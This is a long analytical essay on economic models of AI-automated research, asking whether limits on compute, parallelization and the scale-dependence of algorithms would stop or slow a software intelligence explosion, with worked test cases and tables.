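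If the respondents had equal compute in mind, a gain of that size is hard to fit under a maximum speed of 6. It would use up most of the room for improvement before AI had surpassed the best humans. (A real company already employs some of its best people, so its own gain would be smaller.)

A sceptic can accept the survey and still argue that there is a ceiling. L counts human equivalents, so a brilliant researcher can count as a hundred ordinary ones, but F has the same limit however large L grows. More intelligent researchers raise that limit only if they get more information from each unit of compute, for example by choosing better experiments, which has the same effect as increasing K. The disagreement is then about how much information researchers waste today, which is a question about AI research rather than factories.

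Davidson lists the arguments roughly in order of increasing importance, and the last is that there are several routes to better AI. Researchers might extrapolate from tiny experiments, design much better ones, or improve the software that surrounds a finished model. The CES form with a negative ρ is a "weakest link" model, in which one stalled input halts progress. But if one of these routes needs little compute, researchers can take it, so the bottleneck applies only if every route is short of compute.

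This works if each route can sustain progress on its own, but not if the routes improve different parts of one system. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which two necessary processes each initially use half the compute. Making one of them infinitely efficient only doubles overall efficiency. Some parts also have little room to improve. For instance, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this pattern to produce "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves whatever it can improve easily and progress then stalls until the rest improves.

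Davidson's simplest argument, listed just before this one, is that a maximum speed below 10 seems implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Davidson formed this view after talking with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. They could run experiments more carefully, optimise every part of the software and find much better algorithms. A washing-machine factory would gain much less from unlimited thought. With equal weights, a maximum of 10 corresponds to a ρ of −0.3 and a maximum of 30 to −0.2, so Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Davidson grants that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed, and thinks that position is worth exploring.

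The value of ρ implied by a given maximum speed depends heavily on the weights, which Davidson treats as less important. With ρ at −0.2 and λ at 1, the maximum speed is about 410 if the compute share γ is 0.3, 32 if it is 0.5 and only 4 if it is 0.75. Earlier evidence did not rule out any share in that range. With a compute share of two-thirds, ρ must be at least −0.18 for the maximum speed to reach 10, or at least −0.11 if λ is 0.6. Someone sure of the maximum speed therefore can't say much about ρ without also knowing γ.

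History provides some independent support for values of ρ near 0. The CES form is symmetric, so if a shortage of compute caps what labour can do, a shortage of labour also caps what compute can do. Compute for AI experiments has grown far faster than the number of researchers since the early 2010s. If ρ were strongly negative, labour should have become the bottleneck, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips. OpenAI shows little sign of this, as its compute spending has recently grown faster than its staff. The argument is weaker if the scarce input is the number of large experiments, since those have become more expensive over the same period.

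### What a ρ between −0.2 and 0 would mean

Davidson infers from this range that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages, because the predictions for −0.2 and 0 hardly differ until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This understates the difference. With equal weights and a λ of 1, a thousandfold rise in labour already gives a predicted increase of 10-fold for −0.2 and 32-fold for 0.

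The larger difference is in whether progress accelerates. With Davidson and Houlden's middle estimates, progress accelerates slightly in the Cobb-Douglas form. If ρ is −0.2 instead, labour's weight falls low enough to end the acceleration once labour has risen a little over fivefold. With an r of 4, the top of the historical range that Eth and Davidson gave, acceleration ends once labour has risen about 240-fold. Both increases are well short of the thousandfold rise in the test case, so progress would be slowing from the moment the new researchers started work.

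Fading progress can still be fast, however. Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. If software normally triples in efficiency each year, that improvement would normally take more than ten years, so the pace would have to average about ten times its old level. The test case can't reach that average, because its pace peaks at 3.4 times the old level. Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%.

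Later models still use σ values from the wider economy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes a σ of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation and applies it to the tasks that make up AI research. Tadepalli notes that similar growth models use 0.5 to 0.67. Tadepalli's highest value, 0.83, corresponds to a ρ of −0.2, the lowest value in Davidson's preferred range.

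The scarce input in Tadepalli's model is different, though. It is human labour on tasks that AI can't yet do, and the model leaves experiment compute out. Even unlimited AI labour can't raise research effort above

L · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is human labour only and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. With σ at 0.61, halving the share left to humans raises this ceiling about sixfold. Better AI can do more tasks, so the ceiling rises with A. On Tadepalli's central estimates it rises about 11-fold for each doubling of cumulative research, far more than acceleration requires.

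Software progress can therefore accelerate even when inputs are complementary, if better software can reduce the need for the scarce input. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that bottlenecks across the whole economy don't prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. Their result also relies on higher output funding more research, a feedback loop that doesn't operate while compute is fixed.

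### Limits on working in parallel

Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, has proposed another moving ceiling, which is how much research can usefully happen at once. This ceiling would exist even if AI could do every research task and chips were plentiful (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*).

Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at the same time. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and includes Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

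The usual exponent λ also represents the difficulty of working in parallel, but it assumes that each doubling of the workforce has the same proportional effect. If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce raises the pace by 52% whether there are a thousand researchers or a trillion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with an earlier version of the objection, in which a growing population of AI researchers does the most parallelizable tasks first, so each further group is left with tasks that are harder to do in parallel.

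In the 2026 version, effective research input is whichever is scarcer: the raw inputs or the technology for using them in parallel. Trammell states the rule in words. A simple way to write it, which also makes it possible to run the test case, is

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · min(R, P)^λ, with P = p · A^π

R is raw research effort, P is the amount of effort that researchers can use at once, p is the starting level of P, and π (an exponent here) is the percentage by which P rises when A rises by 1%. Research effort and the software level A are now complements, so a huge workforce is of little use until A has risen enough for its effort to be usable.

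Trammell distinguishes three cases, which correspond to ranges of π if raw effort grows in proportion to A:

1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs (π of 1 or more), the conventional result holds and progress accelerates when φ + λ > 1.
2. If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than ideas get harder to find (π between 1/r and 1), progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
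3. If it only just keeps up with the difficulty of ideas (π equal to 1/r), automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth then stays exponential.

If π is lower still, growth slows down. In the test case, where r is 1.5, this happens when π is below about 0.67.

The first jump depends on how much spare capacity exists when the new researchers arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that today's tools could support 30 times the present effort. A thousandfold rise in labour would then speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.6, or about 8, compared with 63 in the labour-only equation. Each later doubling of A would take about 5% less time than the one before if π is 0.8, and about 7% more if π is 0.5.

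Trammell describes two obstacles that P has to cover. The first is the serial depth of experiments. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each run. The second is coordination. A million automated researchers have to plan work that doesn't overlap, learn from one another's results, and combine what they produce.

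Coordination may be much easier for AI than for people, because copies can start with identical knowledge and share code and records without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time rise in the number of researchers who can work together. But copies of one model tend to share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, however.

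The parallelization ceiling differs from the compute ceiling in what can raise it. In the CES form with σ below 1, only more chips can raise the compute ceiling, so progress fades whenever φ is below 1, however high r is. In Trammell's model, better software raises the parallelization ceiling. Progress still fades if r is below 1, but if r is above 1, the outcome depends on π. More chips might do little to raise this ceiling, because they don't make a training run's steps happen any sooner. A laboratory could also face both ceilings at once, and the lower one would then determine its rate of progress.

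Past growth rates provide little evidence about π because, Trammell thinks, a lack of research inputs has usually limited progress, rather than the parallelization ceiling. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work would give an estimate of P, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly investment can raise it.

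To measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. They note that this would be expensive, and that using AI labour in place of human labour could make it cheaper. AI labour would also allow much larger differences in labour between teams, which are necessary because doubling labour produces almost the same result for every value of ρ in dispute.

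## Compute that raises the value of existing ideas

In the co-input forms, compute helps researchers find ideas. More compute can also raise the value of ideas already found, because some ideas improve efficiency more at larger scales. The best-documented case is the Transformer, which from 2017 replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network) as the standard architecture for language models. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an LSTM needs about 6 times as much training compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^15 arithmetic operations, and about 28 times as much to match one trained with 10^17.

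Here, compute multiplies the value of existing ideas. A modeller can apply the multiplier either to the value of ideas in use or to their contribution to further research.

### Two multipliers

A *use multiplier* leaves the idea production equation as dA/dt = θ · A^φ · L^λ, with no compute in it. Compute affects only the efficiency that developers get in practice:

measured efficiency = A · K^μ

Here K is the scale at which developers apply their ideas, roughly the compute of a large training run, not experiment compute. The exponent μ (mu) sets how strongly K raises the value of those ideas. If μ is 0.4, a training run ten times as large makes the same ideas 2.5 times as valuable.

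A *discovery multiplier* goes inside the equation. Compute makes the existing stock of ideas more fruitful as a source of new ones:

dA/dt = θ · (K^μ · A)^φ · L^λ

K again stands for experiment compute. For example, a laboratory that can train an architecture at many scales learns more about the architecture's weaknesses and so sees more ways to improve it.

Multiplying out the bracket gives

dA/dt = θ · K^(μφ) · A^φ · L^λ

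which has the same shape as the Cobb-Douglas form. Compute has the exponent μφ where the Cobb-Douglas form has γλ, and labour has λ where the Cobb-Douglas form has (1−γ)λ. Data on the pace of progress can at best reveal how strongly the pace responds to chips and to researchers. They can't reveal which formula produced the response.

One informal guess about Anthropic, for instance, implied exponents of 0.58 for labour and 0.24 for compute. In the Cobb-Douglas form, these correspond to a λ of 0.82 and a compute share of 0.29. With a discovery multiplier, they correspond to a λ of 0.58 and, if φ is 0.6, a μ of 0.4. A thousandfold rise in labour speeds up progress about 57-fold in both cases.

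The only real difference between the Cobb-Douglas form and a discovery multiplier is a rule about the exponents. In the Cobb-Douglas form, the exponents on compute and labour must sum to λ, because doubling both inputs exactly doubles research effort. With a discovery multiplier, they sum to λ + μφ. The rule matters when a modeller takes λ from another source, as in the common test case. With λ fixed at 0.6 and a compute share of two-thirds, labour's exponent in the Cobb-Douglas form is 0.2, and the first jump is a factor of about 4. With a discovery multiplier, labour's exponent stays at 0.6, so the first jump is a factor of about 63, and progress keeps accelerating if φ + λ > 1, as in the labour-only equation.

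Company budgets are evidence against a labour exponent as high as 0.6. Whichever formula is right, a laboratory that minimises its costs spends on chips and salaries in proportion to the exponents on compute and labour. If two-thirds of the money goes on compute, compute's exponent must be twice labour's, so a labour exponent of 0.6 implies a compute exponent of 1.2. A laboratory that lost nine-tenths of its chips would then progress about 16 times more slowly. The researchers whom the *AI 2027* forecasters interviewed expected such a loss to slow their progress by only 40%.

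A discovery multiplier also gives implausible results unless φ is clearly positive, meaning that existing ideas help researchers find new ones. Compute amplifies the effect of past ideas on the search for new ones, so if past ideas make the search harder, compute makes it harder still. With Jones's estimate of −2 for φ in the US economy and a μ of 0.5, doubling compute would halve the pace of discovery. That can't be right for experiments, since a laboratory could leave the extra chips switched off. With a φ of about zero, which is the average from the paper counts in three fields of AI, experiment compute would have little or no effect.

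### What a sudden rise in compute would show

A sudden increase in compute would separate the two multipliers. Suppose μ is 0.4, φ is 0.6, and a laboratory's compute rises tenfold overnight while its human staff stays the same.

With a use multiplier, measured efficiency rises 2.5-fold as soon as the laboratory trains a model at the new scale, and then goes on growing at the old rate. With a discovery multiplier, nothing happens to the level at first. The pace of progress rises 1.7-fold and then falls back as ideas get harder to find, by which time the level is about four times as high as it would otherwise have been. (The Cobb-Douglas form also predicts faster growth and no immediate rise in level, so this test can't distinguish it from a discovery multiplier.)

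There have been few such steps. Compute has grown fairly smoothly, and under smooth growth both multipliers have the same effect. Measured efficiency rises steadily, and faster than researchers alone would have achieved. New data centres also tend to increase the size of experiments and final training runs at the same time.

Researchers can test for a use multiplier without waiting for a step by training an old algorithm and a new one at several scales and checking whether the gap between them widens.

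### Measuring the value of an idea at different scales

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, training LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same text. The largest model had 29 million parameters (its adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors.

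Loss is a model's error in predicting the next piece of text. It can't fall below a certain minimum, because text is never fully predictable. The measured excess over that minimum shrank in proportion to compute^(−0.067) for LSTMs and compute^(−0.093) for modern Transformers. To match a Transformer that used K operations, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to K^(0.093/0.067), or K^1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's rises as K^0.39, so μ is 0.39. Each doubling of the Transformer's compute increases its advantage by about 31%.

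Most later ideas did not behave like this. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reversing four later improvements. Its exponent was 0.089, which gives the modern version a μ of only about 0.04 relative to the retro one. Together, the four improvements reduced compute only 1.33-fold, although their individually measured savings multiply to 3.55-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T, so the experiment would overstate the modern engine's contribution.

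They found a strong scale effect for one other change, a new rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training text. The widely used Kaplan rule, from 2020, favoured larger models. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper showed that developers should have been using much more text. According to Forethought, the two rules perform about equally well at 10^20 operations, but the newer one is at least ten times as efficient at the scale of leading models. This is an unusual use multiplier, because the new rule is worth more at scale mainly because the old one wastes more compute there.

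Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10^22 operations as the frontier of 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTM to Transformer gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, and everything else they measured 2.6-fold, which multiply to about 3,360-fold since 2012. At 10^16 operations, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period.

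Earlier work had estimated a much smaller gain from the Transformer. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the Transformer was worth almost two years of progress, or about an 8-fold gain at the rate the same research found. That method fitted one statistical trend to many published models and assumed that software improves at a steady rate regardless of scale.

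### Re-reading past progress

With compute fixed, K^μ is a constant, so measured efficiency grows at the same rate as A. Labour keeps its full exponent, so in the test case the first jump is again about 63. If nothing else changed, a use multiplier would give the same forecast as the labour-only equation.

The estimate of r changes because it depends on how fast software efficiency grew in the past. If efficiency is really A · K^μ, part of that growth came from scaling up training runs and would stop once compute stopped growing.

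Forethought cites two figures from an early version of the Gundlach paper that indicate how large this part may be. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold as compute grew, but it would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Growth rates depend on logarithms, and the logarithm of 155 is 51% of the logarithm of 21,400, so about half of the progress came from what ideas contributed at a fixed scale. Counting only that half lowers r in the test case from 1.5 to about 0.76.

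An r below 1 means progress fades after the jump, but it doesn't determine how. Since r equals λ/(1−φ), the correction could mean that past ideas help less than economists thought (a lower φ) or that additional researchers contribute less (a lower λ).

| Reading of past progress | λ | φ | r | First jump | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas account for all of it | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.5 | about 63 | 87% |
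| Ideas account for half, and φ is lower | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.76 | about 63 | 114% |
| Ideas account for half, and λ is lower | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.76 | about 8 | 107% |

These last two rows imply very different rates of progress. Suppose measured efficiency had been tripling every year, with ideas at a fixed scale contributing a factor of 1.7. If φ is the lower exponent, software improves more than 40,000-fold in the first year after the jump. If λ is lower, it improves about 43-fold. Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as five orders of magnitude of improvement in a year, and the first figure comes close to that even though progress slows from the start.

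The correction concerns the training runs in which developers use ideas, so it can also be combined with a compute share, which concerns the experiments in which they find those ideas. With a compute share of two-thirds, the return to extra labour alone would fall from 0.76 to 0.25.

### Checking the figure of one half

Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 6,930-fold in the abstract for a 2026 conference, then lowered it to 3,360-fold in the revised paper. Forethought dates the 21,400-fold and 155-fold gains to the eight years from 2017 to 2025, which gives doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. Cunningham and colleagues take slower rates from the same research, 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. At those rates, the two gains would take about 11 and 12 years. The longer period is probably right, because the paper's baseline is an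 LSTM of the kind available in 2012.

The dates don't affect the split between scale and ideas, because both gains cover the same years. The choice of figures does affect it, though not enough to bring r back above 1 in the test case:

| Figures used | Gain with growing compute | Gain at fixed scale | Share from ideas at fixed scale | r in the test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, fixed at 10^18 | 21,400-fold | 155-fold | 51% | 0.76 |
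| Annual rates | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5-fold a year | 44% | 0.66 |
| Revised version, fixed at 10^16 | 3,360-fold | about 20-fold | 37% | 0.55 |
| Revised version, fixed at 10^18 | 3,360-fold | roughly 100-fold | 57% | 0.85 |

(The 100-fold figure in the last row is an interpolation from the paper's results at other scales.)

An r of 1.5 would stay above 1 only if ideas at a fixed scale accounted for at least two-thirds of the gain. If r starts at 1.9, the central estimate for language models based on paper counts, the same four shares give results between 0.70 and 1.08, so progress might or might not accelerate.

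All these figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by widening or narrowing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If the gain at 10^16 operations is held at 20-fold, r in the test case would range only from 0.43 to 0.73, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size. Better-tuned LSTMs could also narrow the gap. Researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers but have published very little about scaling LSTMs.

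### One discovery behind most of the record

In the revised figures, the switch from LSTM to Transformer accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain. Adding the Chinchilla correction, the other scale-dependent change, brings the total to 88%. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of the first version of its paper, attributed 91% of the gain at the 2025 frontier to these two changes.

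The Transformer also accounts for most of the half that is supposed to measure ideas alone. Forethought notes that the 155-fold gain at 10^18 operations comes almost entirely from the switch to the Transformer, and that the doubling time would otherwise be far longer than 13 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that later improvements to the core learning algorithm have added perhaps a 10-fold gain since 2018. That is an increase of roughly a third a year, while modellers usually use a threefold annual gain in the equation.

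So an r of 0.76 is largely an inference from one discovery. The idea production equation treats progress as steady, with twice the effort producing predictably more ideas. If most of the gain comes from rare changes of architecture, a thousand times as many researchers might find three successors to the Transformer in a month, or they might spend years refining the Transformer itself. We can't judge which is likelier from eleven years of data that include only one such change.

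Another problem with the formula A · K^μ is that it gives all ideas the same μ. In the experiments, μ is 0.39 for a Transformer compared with an LSTM and close to zero for a modern Transformer compared with an old one. The rate of progress therefore depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network handles each piece of text. The series improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold.

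The choice of fixed scale creates a similar difficulty. At a fixed 10^16 operations the gain since 2012 is 20-fold, but at a fixed 1.3 × 10^22 it is the full 3,360-fold, because a developer with that much compute in 2012 would have had the whole gain as soon as the new ideas arrived. The figure of one half applies if compute stopped growing when training runs were small. A company that automates its research today would have its compute fixed at a scale millions of times larger, so it would immediately get the large-scale gains from any new architecture. This weakens the case for halving r, but it doesn't justify returning to the original 1.5, which still includes gains from scaling up old ideas.

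### Gains outside the experiments

The gain from the mixture-of-experts design may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assign it a constant twofold gain, based on earlier comparisons. Forethought cites two later estimates that are much higher, 7-fold at 10^22 operations and 20-fold at 10^20, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a similar pattern for multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs and has minimal benefit in small models but much more in large ones. If these cases are typical, scale accounts for more than half of past progress.

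Better training data may not become more valuable with scale. Epoch AI doubts that algorithms alone explain past efficiency gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs, yet a tenfold annual gain would make the later one about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI attributes most of the difference to data, including text that stronger models have written to train weaker ones. In one early case, a model that learned from another kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Gains of this kind don't obviously need large scale, and some may shrink with it. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training data helped small runs and hurt very large ones.

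How much this changes r depends on the total rate of software progress, because the correction is a subtraction:

growth of A = growth of measured efficiency − μ × growth of training compute

Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If μ is 0.39, that growth would have raised measured efficiency about 1.8-fold a year with no new ideas. On a logarithmic scale, this is about half of a threefold annual gain, which agrees with the Gundlach figures. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes improvements made after initial training, is a tenfold annual gain, with a range from 2-fold to 50-fold. Scaling up compute would account for a quarter of that tenfold gain on the same scale.

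With research effort measured by OpenAI's staff growth, the subtraction lowers r from 1.3 to about 0.6 if efficiency triples each year, and from 2.7 to about 2.0 if it rises tenfold. Progress still accelerates in the tenfold case, but that result assumes that improvements after initial training don't depend on scale. Forethought suspects that they do, especially reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model has to solve some of the problems before it can learn from its successes, and small models seem to stop improving at a far lower level of performance than larger models that have trained for longer. Nobody has measured this as carefully as Gundlach and colleagues measured the Transformer, so it is still unclear whether progress would accelerate at the tenfold rate.

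### Ideas that stop paying without more compute

With a use multiplier, a new idea still pays off when compute is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues consider a harsher possibility in an appendix to their paper. The usual model of AI capability, C, is

C = A · T

where T is training compute. They regard the Gundlach experiments as conclusive evidence against this form, and as an extreme alternative they propose

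C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms now help only while there is enough training compute to use them. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² regardless of further research.

The two formulas can fit the same history. Suppose A and T both triple every year. Under either formula, capability rises ninefold a year, and an economist who divides it by T correctly finds that A is tripling. Now suppose the second formula holds and A is already far above T. Capability still rises ninefold a year, because T² does, so the same division still gives a threefold annual gain in "software". But that gain comes from the growth of compute, and it would appear even if researchers produced no new ideas.

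In the test case, a thousandfold rise in labour would still make A grow 63 times as fast at first. But once A reached T, capability would stop improving, including that of the automated researchers, which would break the feedback loop. This is a stricter limit than the ceiling in the CES form, where research effort stops rising but progress continues.

Cunningham and colleagues raise an objection to their own model. Developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they were scaling up. A company that expects ten times as much compute next year has little reason to look for methods that get more out of this year's compute, and a company without the compute to use an algorithm has no reason to look for it and no way to check that it works. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that prices and available quantities influence what inventors work on. If compute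 stopped growing, automated researchers would look for algorithms that suit a fixed amount of compute, as academic laboratories already do to some extent, and rapid progress might still be possible.

This is a fair objection to assuming that past patterns must hold. The Gundlach figures could understate what researchers would achieve at a fixed scale, but the objection is not evidence that many good fixed-scale ideas exist. Academics with small budgets have been looking for such ideas for years, and the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested at small scale were modest. But a thousandfold larger workforce would far outnumber these academics, and a fixed budget at a leading company would be enormous by their standards.

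Scale-dependence also affects the calibration in which acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by at least about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues derived that threshold by assuming that a 1% gain in software efficiency improves capability as much as 1% more training compute, and they acknowledge that scale-dependent progress breaks this equality. With μ at 0.39, 1% more compute improves capability as much as a 1.39% gain in A, which would raise the threshold to about 21%, before any correction to r.

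### Richer sets of ideas at larger scales

Two readers who commented on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* drew opposite forecasts from the same evidence. One concluded that an explosion driven by software alone was unlikely or would be slow, since little progress has come from ideas that didn't need more hardware. The other replied that if two changes had produced 91% of the gain, nobody could say what a third might do.

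Forethought develops the second view, in which ideas depend on scale. Each new scale of training opens its own pool of possible improvements, which researchers start exploring when their compute first reaches that scale and gradually use up. In the standard picture, researchers draw from a single pool, however much compute they have. If ideas do depend on scale, estimates of progress at a fixed scale come from old, small-scale pools, which may be a poor guide to the pool at 10^27 operations, let alone 10^32.

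Larger scale could also make good ideas easier to recognise. A new architecture has to beat an established one that researchers have spent years tuning. If its advantage is 10%, a clumsy first attempt will probably lose, and its inventor may abandon the idea. If the advantage is a thousandfold, even a bad implementation wins easily. Forethought suggests that extra compute could therefore replace some of the judgement researchers need to choose which ideas to pursue. Compute would then make discoveries more valuable and also speed up discovery, which is the effect a discovery multiplier describes.

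The main support for richer pools is analogy. Forethought mentions that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many things that no other primate can. It also mentions that there is more to gain from organising ten thousand people well than from organising ten. These comparisons make it plausible that larger systems leave more room for improvement, but they are not evidence of how quickly researchers would find the improvements.

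For a laboratory with fixed compute, a rich pool of ideas would matter most early on. Frontier training runs have been growing 4- to 5-fold a year, so human researchers have had little time to explore each scale before moving to the next, and a thousandfold larger workforce could find a great deal that they missed. But the pool would be finite, and the laboratory would need more chips to open another. In the idea production equation, φ would start high and fall as the pool emptied, so progress would come in a burst and then slow. The date of automation would also matter, because a company that automated its research after another hundredfold growth in compute would start with a pool that nobody can sample today. The company would still need enough compute to test ideas that show a benefit only above a certain scale.

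## A minimum amount of compute for each experiment

Researchers can't test an idea on small models if it helps only in large ones, however carefully they plan. If every experiment needs some minimum amount of compute, a laboratory that already runs as many experiments as its chips allow gains nothing from another researcher. The co-input forms leave out this limit. In the Cobb-Douglas form, enough labour makes up for any shortage of chips, and even in the CES form an extra researcher nearly always adds a little.

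The strictest version of this idea is

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · N^λ, with N = min(b · L, K/m)

- N is the number of useful experiments in a month.
- b is the number of experiments that one unit of labour can run in a month.
- m is the least compute that an informative experiment needs.

This is the CES form with σ = 0. Writing it this way helps because a company could count the inputs. Its managers could estimate how many experiments their staff would run with unlimited chips, and how many their chips would support with unlimited staff.

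In the common test case, the first jump depends only on how much compute is spare when the new researchers arrive. If the staff were already using all the compute, N stays the same and the first jump is 1, meaning the pace doesn't change. If the chips could support ten times as many experiments as the staff were running, the pace rises by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4, and most of the thousandfold rise in labour is wasted.

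From then on N is constant, so progress slows as it would for a research team of fixed size. Each doubling of A takes 32% longer than the one before. The table assumes that software had been tripling every year.

| Experiments the chips can support, relative to the number now run | First jump | Time until the pace falls back to its old level | Gain in A by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | none |
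| 3 | 1.9 | 1.1 years | 5-fold |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.7 years | 32-fold |
| 30 | 7.7 | 2.0 years | 164-fold |

In the first row, software progress slows despite full automation, because the old pace relied on a growing supply of chips and staff. Software improves about 2.5-fold in the first year and 1.9-fold in the second.

Tenfold spare capacity is probably too high an estimate, because companies have little reason to pay for chips that their staff can't use. But some slack exists, since failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs make experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs do (Denain and Wu 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). If tireless automated researchers got three times as much useful work out of the same chips, the first jump would be about 1.9.

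The *AI 2027* interviews suggest a similar figure. The researchers interviewed expected that having a tenth of the compute would slow them by 40%. With a strict minimum and a λ of 0.6, this implies that today's chips could support about four times as many experiments as the staff now run, which would give a first jump of 2.4. But the researchers may have assumed that they would run smaller experiments, which a strict minimum rules out.

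The strict form also treats all experiments as equally useful. Abundant researchers could choose experiments better, and if they then learned as much from each one as researchers learn from five today, the pace would rise by a further factor of 2.6. The gain would be one-off unless their choices kept improving.

### Near-frontier experiments as an input

Whitfill and Wu propose a softer version, in which labour can still partly replace experiments. They were dissatisfied with their own baseline equation because the compute it requires for research doesn't depend on how large the leading models are. As those models grow, they reason, a company has to run larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. In place of K they therefore use

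E = x · (research compute) / (training compute)

E is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, where a near-frontier experiment uses a fixed fraction of the compute of the company's largest training run. E then replaces K in the CES form, which combines it with labour.

The factor x is the gain from extrapolating from small runs. Suppose a company has as much research compute as training compute. If only full-size experiments are informative, x is 1 and the company can run one experiment. If experiments a thousandth of that size are just as informative, x is 1,000 and it can run a thousand. The strict form is the special case in which σ is 0 and m equals the training compute divided by x.

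In the test case, research compute and training compute are both fixed, so E is constant, as K was. For any given σ and compute share, the first jump and the later slowdown are therefore the same as in the ordinary CES form. The choice of input affects the forecast mainly through σ, because in Whitfill and Wu's data labour and compute look like substitutes when K is the input and complements when E is.

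It also matters once compute starts growing again. Doubling a company's chips doubles K, but E stays the same if the company divides the chips as before, because its largest training run doubles too. To run more near-frontier experiments, the company would have to increase its research compute faster than the size of its largest run.

A constant x leaves the conditions for acceleration the same as in the ordinary CES form, because when compute is fixed, x only multiplies another constant. If σ is below 1, a higher x raises the ceiling on research effort, but the ceiling still doesn't rise with A. If σ equals 1, x multiplies the pace by the constant x^(γλ). If σ is above 1, the labour term eventually outgrows the term containing x.

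The first jump doesn't depend on x either, provided that x is the same before and after automation and the compute share is known.

A *change* in x does affect the pace. If automated researchers could learn as much as people do from runs a tenth of the size, the effect would be the same as ten times the research compute. The pace would rise by a further factor of 2.5 in the Cobb-Douglas form with a compute share of two-thirds, and by a factor of 4 under a strict minimum with no spare compute. The condition itself would change only if x kept rising as software improved.

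Whitfill and Wu's example of a constant x is a world in which AI systems extrapolate no better than people do. That would be a strange weakness in systems that can do every other part of AI research. Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly produce better methods of extrapolation, but it is much harder to say how much better those methods could get.

### A limit on speed or a limit on level

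In the equations so far, the minimum limits the *speed* of progress. In the strict form, A keeps rising as long as the experiments continue, but more and more slowly. However, different ideas may have different minimum scales, in which case fixed compute also limits the *level* that software can reach.

Suppose a company doesn't have enough compute to run any experiment above a certain size. It can test only the ideas whose minimum compute is below that limit. These ideas are a finite set with a finite total value, so adding researchers uses them up sooner but doesn't increase their total value.

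If the set is worth a 100-fold gain in efficiency, a company whose software efficiency triples every year will exhaust it in about 4.2 years. At 63 times that pace, which is the first jump in the labour-only equation, it would take about 24 days. Progress would then stop until more chips arrived. Under a strict minimum with no spare compute, the same gain takes about 12 years, but progress continues afterwards.

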